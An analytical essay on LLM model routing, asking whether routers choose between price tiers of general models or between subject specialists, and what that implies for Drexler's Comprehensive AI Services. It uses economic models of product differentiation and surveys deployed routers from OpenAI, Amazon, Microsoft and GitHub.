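# Price tiers and task specialties in AI model routing as evidence about specialized AI services

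## The prediction of specialized AI services and how model routers work

A model router picks which of several AI models will answer each user request. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Providers usually charge for them by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, and prices vary widely. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared twelve commercial models in *FrugalGPT* and found that ten million tokens of input cost $30 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 20 cents with GPT-J, a much smaller model. Anyone who can predict which requests the cheaper model will handle well can save most of that difference, which is the usual reason for using a router.

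Routers also bear on an older question about what form advanced AI will take. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that general capability would come from a growing collection of AI services, each suited to some range of tasks, with no need for a single all-purpose mind. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Such a collection needs something to match each task to a suitable service, and a router resembles this. How close the resemblance is depends on whether routers choose among models that are good at different things or among models that do everything, some of which are better and more expensive.

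### Why Drexler expected specialists

According to a short definition on the discussion forum LessWrong, an AI service does a task with limited resources in limited time and delivers a limited result. Translating a contract is a service, but pursuing an open-ended goal indefinitely is not. Drexler contrasted his model with the older picture of advanced AI as a system that pursues such goals. The term "service" refers to what a system delivers, however engineers build it.

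Drexler's case for specialists starts from human organizations. A large company does what no single person can by dividing the work among people who know different things. He cites Adam Smith on pin-making, then gives two reasons why the pattern should also hold for machines.

One of Drexler's arguments for specialized AI services concerns learning. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations in parallel because these fields hardly depend on one another. People have to divide learning this way, since they learn slowly and there is too much to know. Drexler thinks similar reasoning applies to machines, so it makes sense to run separate training for bodies of knowledge that are only loosely connected.

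The other reason is that merging the daily work of a chemist and a financial manager would bring little benefit, even for a worker without human limits on attention and memory. Somebody has to coordinate the two, to run a chemical plant for instance, but coordination uses only a small part of what each specialist knows. In Drexler's view, putting the whole job into one opaque system would still leave a division of labor inside the system, where nobody could see it.

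He therefore expected diminishing returns from attempts to make a single system generalize across the full range of human knowledge, and found it difficult to imagine what that could mean. "Generality is a challenge, not a default," he wrote of the AI of his day, when separate networks recognized faces, classified images, played Go and translated sentences.

The premise that bodies of knowledge are loosely connected is the weak point here. If a model that studies chemistry thereby gets better at law, separate training loses that benefit. Large pretrained models, which learn nearly every subject in one training run, have since become the standard objection to CAIS. The argument about doing the work also has a gap. Even if merging tasks brings little benefit, it may not do any harm, so the argument gives no reason to split a model that already does both jobs well.

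### Matching tasks to services

A system of specialized AI services needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler proposes using embeddings, a technique already used in neural networks. An embedding is a list of tens to thousands of numbers that represents an image, a sentence or a product, with similar things getting similar numbers. Each list marks a point in a space with many dimensions. He suggests a "task space" of this kind, in which matching would work as follows.

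1. The system turns the task at hand into a vector, that is, a point in the space.
2. Every available service already has a vector of its own in the same space. Joint training lines up the two sets, so that a task lands near the services that do it well.
3. The system measures how close the task lies to each service. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one. In a space of many dimensions two random vectors score close to 0, and a score well above 0 marks near neighbors.
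4. The system calls the nearest service, or several near ones. In a well-trained space, distance predicts performance.

These methods were already in use in 2019. Drexler cites a search algorithm that could find a hundred near neighbors among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor. He notes that the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers.

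Services cover this space like tiles, with small tiles for narrow services and large tiles for broad ones. A gap between tiles stands for a service that nobody has developed yet. When a task falls into a gap, a slower and more expensive service can fill it by training a new model on demand, and Drexler imagines a still broader layer of automated AI research behind that. Generality depends on the area that all the tiles cover together, so he says good matching tends to "blunt the urgency" of making any one model broader. He also considers task space a useful way of thinking even if some other matching technique turns out better, so a router that works without vectors would not be evidence against his view.

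The contents of a task's vector matter more for judging today's routers. Drexler lists the nature of the task (vision, planning, language), the domain, narrower specifications (an urban, desert or Martian scene) and the kind of output. He also includes model size, latency (the delay before an answer comes), resolution, and whether the use is casual web browsing or safety-critical. Two services that cover the same subjects but differ in size and speed would therefore occupy different points in his vector space. A router that chooses between a large and a small general model does part of the matching he described, so price tiers are consistent with his prediction. They are weak evidence for it, though, because sellers of computing would have reason to offer a fast cheap version and a slow expensive one whether or not specialists had any advantage.

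### What a router does

Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing methods, define a router as a component that receives text and decides which candidate in a pool to call next. The pool is whatever set of models the operator allows, and operators can change it when a new model comes out. The router reads some signal from the request, applies a decision rule, and does so in pursuit of an objective, which the survey writes as a formula:

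$$R(q)=\arg\max_{M}\,\big[\,s(q,M)-\lambda\,C_M(q)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_M(q)\le B$$

Here *q* is the request, and *M* is any model in the pool. The expected quality of the model's answer is *s*, the money, time or energy it takes is *C*, and the operator's budget is *B*. λ is how much quality the operator will give up to reduce *C* by one unit.

Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per request, a large one costs 10 cents, and λ is 0.02 for each cent spent. On an easy request, the small model has an 80% chance of being right and the large one 90%. Their scores are 0.78 and 0.70, so the router picks the small model. On a hard request, the chances are 30% and 85% and the scores are 0.28 and 0.65, so it picks the large one. If the pool instead contains two models at the same price, one stronger in law and the other in programming, the cost terms cancel and the router sorts requests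 by subject. The same formula can therefore choose between price tiers or between specialists, depending on which models the operator puts in the pool.

Routers also differ in the signal they use. Varangot-Reille and colleagues distinguish routers that infer the subject of a request and send it to a model trained for that subject from routers that estimate the request's difficulty and look for a model with sufficient reasoning ability. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes RouteLLM, a well-known router of the second kind that chooses between two models. Its developers collected human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, and trained a predictor of how likely a strong, expensive model is to beat a weak, cheap one on a given request. Decision rules in other routers range from a fixed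 threshold that needs no training to methods that keep adjusting while the system runs. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 672 studies of routing among whole models and found that 83% of that literature uses discrete selection instead of blending candidates.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues' *RouterDC* (2024) also implements something very close to Drexler's mechanism. A small language model turns each question into a vector, and each of seven candidate models has its own vector. During training, the developers run all seven models on questions with known answers. They then adjust the vectors so that each question moves toward the models that did best on it and away from those that failed. A second adjustment keeps similar questions together. The router sends each new question to the model whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the question's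 vector.

Unusually, all seven models in the RouterDC pool have seven or eight billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), so price explains almost nothing about the choice between them. One candidate had extra training in mathematics and another in Chinese. Drexler's matching can therefore work, at least on a small scale and under favorable conditions. The tests included a mathematics benchmark and a Chinese one, where those two candidates might be expected to do well. All seven models also descend from two modest base models, so a buyer with access to a much stronger general model faces a different choice.

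### Cascades

A router of this kind chooses a model before any model has responded. A cascade instead sends the request to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the request on to a more capable model if the answer looks poor.

FrugalGPT, one of the early cascades for language models, uses an ordered list of models, a scoring function that estimates from the question and the answer whether the answer is right, and a score threshold for each step. Chen, Zaharia and Zou trained a small language model as the scorer and used an optimizer to find the list and thresholds that gave the best results within a budget. One of their tasks was to determine from a financial headline which way the price of gold was moving. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimizer chose GPT-J, then AI21's J1-L, then GPT-4. The cascade returns GPT-J's answer if it scores above 0.96. Otherwise it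 sends the question to J1-L and returns that answer if it scores above 0.37. If neither answer scores high enough, the question goes to GPT-4.

This cut the cost by 80% and was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4 alone. Accuracy can improve because the models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right. This is a real difference between the models but a poor example of a specialty, because those headlines are scattered within a single narrow task and GPT-J has no special expertise in gold.

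A cascade may have several models answer the same request, which adds delay and cost. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out that a conventional cascade also cannot choose freely which model comes next, while a router that decides beforehand can choose any model in the pool but cannot change its decision. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe a hybrid that evaluates the current answer and can then send the request to any model in the pool. It generally outperforms both simpler designs, though it still incurs the cost of several attempts.

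Cascading is the less neutral method for comparing model routing with Drexler's prediction. Moslem and Kelleher define it as moving from smaller, faster models to larger, more capable ones. This assumes that the next model up is more likely to be right, whatever the request is about. Evidence that cascades save money is evidence that models can be ranked this way, but it doesn't show whether models of similar overall capability have strengths in different subjects.

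### Experts inside one model

A mixture-of-experts network has a component that routes and "experts" to route between, but all of it lies inside one model. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built a layer containing up to thousands of small networks. At each position in the text a gating network scores these experts, keeps the top few (four, in several of the versions), sets the weight of all others to zero, and adds up the results:

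$$y=\sum_{i} G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

*E* is an expert's output, and *G* is the weight the gate assigns to it. The model doesn't run experts with zero weight, so it can have far more parameters while doing about the same amount of computation per word. The gate and experts are trained together in a single run.

Drexler cited this network as a striking case of specialization because its experts had spontaneously divided up the translation of a sentence, which looks like an indivisible task. He was partly right. Each expert's specialty did emerge spontaneously, but the developers imposed the even spread of work. Shazeer and colleagues report that, without correction, the gate tends to keep favoring the same few experts, so they added penalties to the training to spread the load. In a version with 256 experts and no penalties, the busiest expert carried almost eighteen times the average load, and the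 model predicted text markedly worse.

The experts' specialization was also very narrow. One of the 2,048 experts in a translation network handled the article "a" in phrases such as "plays a central" or "plays a critical"; another handled words about speed. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, automatically labeled hundreds of experts in current models and concluded that they do small jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, rather than specializing in broad subjects such as biology or simply processing single tokens. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), however, found that although experts handle a mixture of domains, every domain it examined makes up a larger share of some experts' work than it does overall.

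Varangot-Reille and colleagues distinguish mixtures of experts from routers by what each requires. A mixture of experts works only among neural networks that developers train together, and the set of experts is fixed once training ends. An individual expert, such as the one for the article "a", cannot be bought separately. A router is separate from its models and can select among them based on price or availability, and its pool may later include models that did not exist when it was built.

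Drexler's scheme covers both, since he describes matching among services that develop within one system as well as among services from independent developers. The network is a fair example of divided labor on his terms. It is much weaker evidence for a market of separate specialists, and may even be evidence against one, because its specialization benefits a single general model that its maker sells whole.

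### Two readings of today's routers

On one reading, routers are the beginning of the ecosystem that Drexler predicted. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully in *Beyond Monoliths*. Several of them work at Martian, a company that builds model routers. They argue that no single model can be the best at every task, and they compare trying to build one to asking a general practitioner to perform brain surgery. Thousands of specialized models already exist on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Quirke and colleagues propose "judge" models to measure what each one does well and routers to send requests accordingly. They also draw on Adam Smith's point that the size of the market limits the division of labor, and they expect models to become more specialized as demand grows.

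The rival reading is that routers choose among general models that providers sell in price tiers. Mai and colleagues describe routing this way, with routine requests going to lightweight, inexpensive models and harder ones to flagships. According to Varangot-Reille and colleagues, most existing approaches aim to save resources. Their table of methods lists fourteen studies under estimating a request's complexity and two under classifying its domain. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) compares seven routing and cascading systems, each of which trades quality against some measure of price, model size, speed or reliance on the larger model. This reading concerns what the models can do and does not imply that they are interchangeable commodities, since a general model may still be hard to replace.

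*xRouter* (2025) gives the tier reading some practical support. Its developers expected a wider pool of models to help, but found that a small pool, preferably from a single family such as OpenAI's GPT-5 series, might work better. They attribute this largely to differences between providers in formats, response structures and error handling. The trouble of managing these differences often outweighed the benefit of diverse capabilities. Better software could remove that obstacle, in which case the finding would be weak evidence about the models themselves.

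The readings are harder to tell apart than they sound. Quirke and colleagues include HybridLLM, which chooses between a small model and a large one, among the advances they expect to support their ecosystem. They also appeal to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that dividing the work is worthwhile even when one party is better at everything. But that principle also fits price tiers. A large model may beat a small one on every request and still be worth reserving for the hard ones, where its lead is greatest. The models then divide the work without any of them specializing in a subject.

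Even a lack of specialists in a router's pool has two possible explanations. Quirke and colleagues say that excellent specialists can't find customers because users prefer single interfaces that do everything. If so, a better router would fix the problem. If the tier reading is correct, specialists are missing because a general model at the right price already does their work well enough, and a better router would have no work to send them.

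## How to tell a price tier from a task specialty

Economists have long faced a similar problem. A shop may stock two kinds of coffee because one is better and more expensive, or because its customers have different tastes, and you can't tell which from sales figures alone. In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) imagine both products at the same price. If every customer would then choose the same one, the products differ in quality, which economists call vertical differentiation. If customers would still choose differently, the differentiation is horizontal.

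*On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) credits the distinction to the economist Kelvin Lancaster and explains it through products' attributes. Two products differ vertically if one has more of everything customers want, and horizontally if each has more of some attributes and less of others. The paper illustrates this with two shops that sell identical goods on a road with houses spread evenly along it. In the horizontal case, which Harold Hotelling described in 1929, both shops stand among the houses. People prefer the nearer shop, so both have customers at equal prices. In the vertical case, zoning rules push both shops onto the road beyond the last house. Everyone then lives closer to the same shop, and the farther one can attract customers only by charging less.

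If all models cost the same, a router choosing between price tiers would send every kind of request to the larger model, while a router choosing between task specialties would still divide requests by subject. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) gives language models as an example of a product that comes in vertically differentiated versions, which differ as price tiers do, though its analysis allows for both kinds of difference. Real pools of models may well contain both, so a useful test has to measure how much specialty there is.

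### Three accuracies

Suppose that requests fall into domains such as code and medicine. Let $w_z$ be the share of requests in domain *z*, and $a_{mz}$ the share of those requests that model *m* answers correctly. Three numbers then describe the pool:

$$B=\max_m\sum_z w_z\,a_{mz}\qquad D=\sum_z w_z\max_m a_{mz}\qquad O=\Pr(\text{at least one model is right})$$

*B* is the accuracy of the best single model, the one an operator would choose if every request had to go to one model. *D* is the accuracy when each domain's requests go to the model that is most accurate in that domain. *O* is the accuracy of an outcome oracle, an imaginary router given advance information about which models will answer each request correctly, so it fails only when every model in the pool fails.

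*B* and *D* use the same accuracies, but the operator adds up the domains before picking a model for *B* and picks a model in each domain before adding up for *D*. *D* is never below *B*, because the operator could still pick the same model in every domain. *D* also can't exceed *O*, because at least one model is right whenever the best model for the domain is right.

The difference *D* − *B* is the domain gain, and it measures specialty. If *b* is the best single model, the domain gain adds up how far *b* falls short of the leader in each domain, weighted by that domain's share of requests:

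$$D-B=\sum_z w_z\left(\max_m a_{mz}-a_{bz}\right)$$

This value is zero when the best single model leads or ties for the lead in every domain, which is the vertical case. It can be positive only if there is a rank reversal, where one model is more accurate than another in one domain and less accurate in a different domain.

*O* − *D* measures complementarity within domains. It is the share of requests that the domain's best model gets wrong and some other model gets right, such as the gold-price headlines that GPT-4 got wrong and GPT-J got right. Studies of routing often report only the whole oracle gap, *O* − *B*, which adds specialty and complementarity together. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark for routing methods, also reports *D*, with datasets as the domains. It calls this measure the "Dataset Oracle", which assigns each dataset to the model with the highest accuracy on it.

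In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) define a more general quantity, the "signal-restricted opportunity". It is the most accuracy that a router could gain over the best single model by using a given signal. The signal can be anything the router sees before any model answers, such as the request's text or length, or a tag. When the signal is a domain tag, the opportunity equals *D* − *B*. They prove that the opportunity always lies between zero and the oracle gap, and that it is zero exactly when the same model is best at every value of the signal.

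Routing may therefore still be useful when the domain gain is zero, because a router that reads the whole request may capture some of *O* − *D*. How much is uncertain, since a request doesn't always reveal what will make a particular model fail. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), which compares 21 routing methods, suggests that further progress may require evidence from a model's first attempt at an answer.

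The choice of domains also affects the result. Splitting a domain in two can raise *D* but never lower it, and doesn't change *O*, so some apparent complementarity can become apparent specialty. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran fourteen models on 294 questions of seven types, and dividing each type by language shifted two questions from complementarity to specialty. If every request were its own domain, and models always repeated their answers, *D* would equal *O* and the distinction would disappear. An analyst should therefore choose a few broad domains before looking at any results.

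### Two invented pools

The following example pools use invented figures. In each pool, half the requests concern code and half concern medicine.

| Pool | Model | Price per 1,000 requests | Code | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Small | $1 | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Tiers | Large | $10 | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Specialties | X | $5 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Specialties | Y | $5 | 65% | 88% | 76.5% |

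In the tier pool, Large is the best single model, with 87.5%. It is also the best model in each domain, so *D* is also 87.5% and the domain gain is 0. In the specialty pool, the best single model is Y, with 76.5%. Sending code to X and medicine to Y gives 90% on code and 88% on medicine, an average of 89%, so the domain gain is 12.5 points. The formula gives the same answer, since Y trails X by 25 points on code, which makes up half of the requests.

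*O* depends on both these accuracies and whether the models fail on the same requests. If Large answers everything that Small can answer, *O* in the tier pool is 87.5%. If their mistakes are independent, both models fail on only 3% of code requests and 6% of medical ones, and *O* is 95.5%. The tier pool then has an oracle gap of 8 points even though neither model has a specialty. The specialty pool has nearly the same *O*, about 95.9%, if its models' mistakes are independent, so a high oracle score doesn't show that a pool contains specialists.

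The domain gain also depends on how often each subject comes up. If code made up only a tenth of the requests, the domain gain in the specialty pool would fall to 2.5 points, even though X would be just as good at code. A small domain gain may therefore come from a large specialty in a rare subject, and benchmarks seldom have the same mix of subjects as a particular buyer's requests.

A dominant model can also hide specialties. Suppose the operator adds a model to the specialty pool that scores 92% in code and 90% in medicine at ten times the price. *B* and *D* are now both 91%, so the domain gain is zero. X and Y are still specialists relative to each other, and a buyer who can't afford the new model would still want both. The domain gain is best calculated twice, once for the whole pool and once among models of similar price.

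### Picking winners on the test data

Accuracies are measured on limited samples of questions, which makes *D* easy to overstate. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 80% in all ten domains of a benchmark with 100 questions per domain. Neither model has a specialty, but in each domain one will usually outscore the other by chance, with an average gap of four or five points, and *D* counts only the higher score. If the models' mistakes are independent, the measured *D* will average about 82.3% instead of 80%.

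*B* also benefits from luck, but less, because the analyst picks only one winner over all 1,000 questions, where good and bad luck mostly cancel. It will average about 80.7%, so the benchmark will show a domain gain of about 1.5 points when the true gain is zero. With eight such models, the false gain rises to about 3.9 points.

The measured domain gain can also be too small. If every domain has a clear winner but the overall contest is close, luck inflates *B* and hardly changes *D*. Shihab and colleagues prove that the measured oracle gap is on average no larger than the true one, because *B* involves choosing a winner from noisy scores and *O* doesn't. Complementarity, *O* − *D*, also tends to be too small when luck inflates *D*.

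Another weakness of *O* is that it depends partly on chance, because many language models answer the same question differently on different attempts and benchmarks often record only one. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) sampled its models 30 times on each problem. With a pool of three models, an oracle that used one recorded answer per model would have scored anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers the benchmark kept.

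Luck can also make an oracle that picks the most reliable model for each problem appear to beat the best single model, even when no model has a specialty. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, compared five copies of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. In one setting, the oracle appeared to beat the best copy by 0.113, but sampling noise alone reproduced 0.096 of that. Their tests did detect specialization in models trained heavily enough on different datasets, so the remainder wasn't small because the tests were unable to detect it.

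Larger pools raise *O* whether or not a router can use the added models. In *OrchSLM* (2026), an experiment with seven small language models, *O* kept rising as the pool grew, while routing accuracy usually peaked at three or four models. The extra models sometimes supplied a correct answer, but they also added consistent wrong answers that made the correct one harder to identify.

An analyst can avoid an inflated *D* by choosing the winner in each domain on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another. Shihab and colleagues split each dataset in half to do this. A model's luck on the first set then doesn't count towards the domain gain, which may even be negative. Shihab and colleagues also give confidence intervals for the best accuracy that a domain tag allows, as long as the analyst names the domains in advance. Lee chose and scored the winners on the same 294 questions,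 with only 14 for each combination of task and language, and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to new questions.

### Domain rules without specialists

Operators also care about price, so someone who looks only at a router's rules can be misled. Suppose the operator of the tier pool treats each dollar per thousand requests as worth 2.5 points of accuracy. The λ in the routing formula represents this tradeoff.

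Small costs $1, so its net scores are 67.5 in code and 57.5 in medicine. Large costs $10 and loses 25 points in each domain, which leaves 65 in code and 60 in medicine. The router should therefore send code to Small and medicine to Large. The same rule would suit two specialists, yet before price is deducted, Large outscores Small by 20 points in code and 25 in medicine.

The domains matter because Large's lead is bigger in medicine. Choosing Large costs an extra $9 for a gain of 20 points in code, or about 2.2 per dollar, and 25 points in medicine, or about 2.8 per dollar. An operator who values a dollar at less than 2.2 points will send everything to Large, and one who values it at more than 2.8 will send everything to Small. The rule divides requests by domain only between those values, where it follows Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage.

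The rule does help this operator, because its average net score is 63.75, while either model alone averages 62.5. But the rule's accuracy is only 77.5%, ten points below Large's. Shihab and colleagues extend their theorem to accuracy minus cost, and on that measure the tier pool has a positive gain from domain tags. The gain shows that the tags help control spending, but it is not evidence about specialty, so a test for specialty has to set λ to zero.

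Shaked and Sutton describe the same effect in economics. Products that differ only in quality can split customers when each sells at its cost of production and that cost rises steeply with quality. Richer customers then prefer better versions, poorer customers prefer cheaper ones, and the market behaves much like Hotelling's street. *Location Models of Horizontal Differentiation* (Cremer and Thisse, 1991) proves that a very large class of Hotelling-type models, including all the common ones, are formally special cases of vertical models. A pattern of who buys what may therefore fit either description, so the comparison at equal prices is especially important.

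In *LLMRank* (2025), an oracle distributed requests among eleven models, including GPT-4. On Abstract2Title, a simple task, it sent 99.61% of requests to Mistral-7B, a small general model, because of its "low cost and sufficient accuracy". The oracle could make that choice even if Mistral-7B were no better at titles than GPT-4, so the high share doesn't show that Mistral-7B specializes in them.

Lee's study, a more recent case, ends with a table that names one model for each of 21 combinations of task and language. Cost decided 16 of these choices, although the table could easily be mistaken for a list of specialists. The chosen model was the sole top scorer in only five combinations. In ten others, it tied for first place and was chosen because it cost less. In the remaining six, it scored one question below the best, but Lee treated small, unstable leads as ties and took the cheaper model.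 For mathematics in Korean, for example, the table names DeepSeek V4 Flash, which answered 13 of 14 questions correctly, rather than GPT-5.6 Luna, which answered all 14 at more than twice the cost.

### What each reading predicts

The tier reading and the specialty reading lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Mostly price tiers | Mostly task specialties |
|---|---|---|
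| Router's pool | General models of different sizes and prices, often from one family | Models of similar price with strengths in different subjects |
| Domain gain | Near zero, both in the whole pool and among models of similar price | Clearly positive on new questions, at least among models of similar price |
| Buyers' choices | Budget and difficulty decide; at equal prices nearly everyone would take the larger model | Subject decides; one buyer uses several models at similar prices |
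| Specialist models | Survive where they are cheaper, and lose customers when general models become as cheap | Keep customers at equal prices, even as general models improve |

The makeup of a pool is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. An operator may leave out a good specialist because its output format is awkward or because nobody has tested it, and no calculation on the remaining models can show what it could have added. The domain gain is better evidence because it compares models directly, but it also covers only the models and domains tested.

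In the vertical case, Gabszewicz and Thisse expect the lower-quality product to sell to people who have less money or care less about quality, so a cheap model's popularity is not evidence of specialty. A few unexpected purchases are not evidence either. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* points out that standard models of demand include a random element in each customer's taste, and in a common version every product finds some buyers at any price. Stronger evidence would be buyers consistently choosing one model for law and another for code when the two cost about the same.

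Neither reading implies that models are commodities. In Shaked and Sutton's analysis, *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982), two firms with identical products compete until price falls to cost, while two firms with products of different quality both make a profit. So even if AI models were fully general, with no rank reversals, their makers could still have considerable power over prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, concludes that the market is not yet a commodity market, which is compatible with both tiers and specialties.

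Competition on quality can also limit how many products survive. In the 1982 model, customers have the same tastes but different incomes. If the richest earns less than four times as much as the poorest, at most two products keep any customers, because competition between the best two lowers their prices so far that nobody would want a worse one even for free. In the 1983 paper, a similar limit applies to the number of profitable firms, however large the market grows, when unit cost rises only slowly with quality. Shaked and Sutton expect this where better quality comes mainly from research and other fixed costs. Horizontal difference sets no such limit, since a growing street has room for another shop between any two. A steadily growing number of specialists would therefore fit Drexler's picture better than a few large general models would.

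Language models only partly meet the condition for a small number of survivors, because training is a fixed cost but a larger model also takes more computing for each request. If the cost per request rises steeply enough with quality, a market can support many price tiers without any specialties, so the number of surviving models isn't enough to show specialization. A medical model that survives because it is small and cheap is another price tier. A medical model is evidence of specialization only if hospitals would still choose it over a general model at the same price.

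## What deployed routers choose between

Outsiders can't calculate the domain gain for most commercial routers, because the companies that run them don't publish each model's accuracy in each domain. Their public documentation does usually describe which models are in the pool, what signal the router takes from a request, and what it optimizes. A router that chooses between price tiers needs a signal of difficulty and aims to save money or time, while one that chooses between specialties needs a signal of subject or kind of task and aims to get the best answer.

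Any account of what a router chooses between needs a date, because model pools change quickly. According to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026), a single update that summer added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family to Microsoft's pool and removed four older models. Customers on default settings got the new pool automatically.

### Routers within one model family

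The best-known router is the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose between a fast OpenAI model and slower OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, the router sent more complicated questions to more powerful models.

Users disliked the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed faults in the routing, raised usage limits and brought back GPT-4o, its main earlier model, for pro users. OpenAI also let people overrule the router by choosing between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. These options differ in speed and effort, and none is for a particular subject.

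In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief news summary, reports that free users' use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% in four months, and that daily use of ChatGPT suffered because people preferred quick answers. Gizmodo's headline gives cost as the reason. Either explanation is consistent with a router that chose between price tiers, since turning off one that chose between equally fast and equally expensive specialists would have saved neither time nor money.

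Amazon's router is even more clearly tiered. It is part of Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that rents out models from several developers. According to AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*, as of August 2026, the customer must choose exactly two models from one family, either Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama or Amazon's Nova. One of the two serves as the fallback. Bedrock predicts the quality of both models' responses to each request and uses the fallback unless the other model's predicted advantage exceeds a threshold set by the customer. For example, if the fallback is the small Claude Haiku and the threshold is 10%, Bedrock uses the larger Claude Sonnet only when it predicts that Sonnet will do at least 10% better.

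The threshold would work just as well for two specialists, so the evidence that the router chooses between tiers comes from which models customers can pair. Models in one family differ mainly in size, as Llama's versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters do. A customer can also pair two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the second is an update of the first. Customers can't pair models from different families, such as Claude for legal work and Llama for code. AWS says the router can't adjust to data about performance in a customer's own application, so a customer who found that one model was better at a task couldn't add that information to the router. The service costs $1 per thousand requests on top of the models' own charges, according to LLM Reference's *Router profile*, and AWS advertises savings of up to 30%.

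### Microsoft's pool of 43 models

A router is more likely to include specialized models if it offers more models from more developers. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's model router in 2025, when it supported only OpenAI's models. By November 2026, the list in Microsoft's *model-router* had grown to 43 models from seven developers, including 24 from OpenAI and ten from Anthropic. Many have names that indicate size or speed, such as "mini", "nano" and "Flash", but none has a name that refers to a domain.

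The router examines the whole request, including earlier messages and any tools the model may use, to estimate the type of task and its difficulty. Microsoft attributes the savings to sorting requests by difficulty. Any capable model can handle an easy coding question, so the router sends it to a cheap one and keeps the frontier models, the most capable on sale, for questions that need them. The router could also have learned that one developer's models are better at code and another's at summaries, because Microsoft trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples that included programming, mathematics and summarization.

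Customers can also choose between three modes. Cost mode favors cheap models, Quality mode picks the best model regardless of price, and Balanced mode, the default, weighs price against quality. In an experiment Microsoft published, Cost mode sent most requests to the smallest class of models and Quality mode sent most to frontier models.

Microsoft recommends Quality mode for "legal review, medical summaries, or complex reasoning" and Cost mode for sorting content and answering simple questions. This is a real example of the domain rule in the invented tier pool, which sent code to Small and medicine to Large. Law and medicine get a more expensive general model, presumably because mistakes in them do more harm, and no legal or medical model is involved.

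Microsoft's pool may also lack specialists for practical reasons. According to InfoQ, the router accepts images but ignores them when it chooses a model, so it can't send an X-ray to whichever model is best at reading X-rays. The longest request it can reliably accept depends on the model with the smallest limit, so adding a specialist with a lower limit could shorten the requests that all users can send.

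Microsoft advises customers to call a model directly for specialized work and to use the router for general traffic. A hospital that processes only radiology reports does not need to choose a model for each one. Some of the most likely users of specialist models therefore have no reason to use a router, which weakens the absence of specialists from the pool as evidence against specialized AI services.

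### Coding tools

GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, has an "Auto" setting that picks the model. At first, the setting chose models for their spare capacity, with little regard to tier or specialty, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection for Copilot in VS Code in public preview* (2025). An operator who does this treats the models as substitutes, at least for a while, which is a small piece of evidence for commoditization but little evidence of what each model does best. Auto still worked this way in several other programming environments in mid-2026, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*.

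GitHub added information about the task to Auto's routing in May 2026. GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) lists reasoning, code complexity, the difficulty of diagnosing a bug, and the need to coordinate tools. Most of these measure how demanding the work is rather than what kind of work it is. Auto's pool also had a price ceiling at the time. It was limited to models with multipliers between 0 and 1, and a model's multiplier determined how much of a subscriber's allowance one request used.

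GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes how the company trained HyDRA, the part of Auto that assesses the task. A less capable model and a more capable one both respond to each training request. GitHub scores the responses, and HyDRA learns when the stronger model adds value. This method works well for learning when a higher tier is worth paying for, but poorly for discovering that two equally capable models have opposite strengths, because each training pair consists of a weaker model and a stronger one.

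GitHub also reports that "no single model consistently performed best across tasks". It explains that cheaper models often achieved the same result and that stronger ones mattered most when a task needed deeper reasoning. A cheap model that ties with an expensive one on easy work isn't better at that work, so the ranking doesn't reverse between tasks as it would if the models had different specialties.

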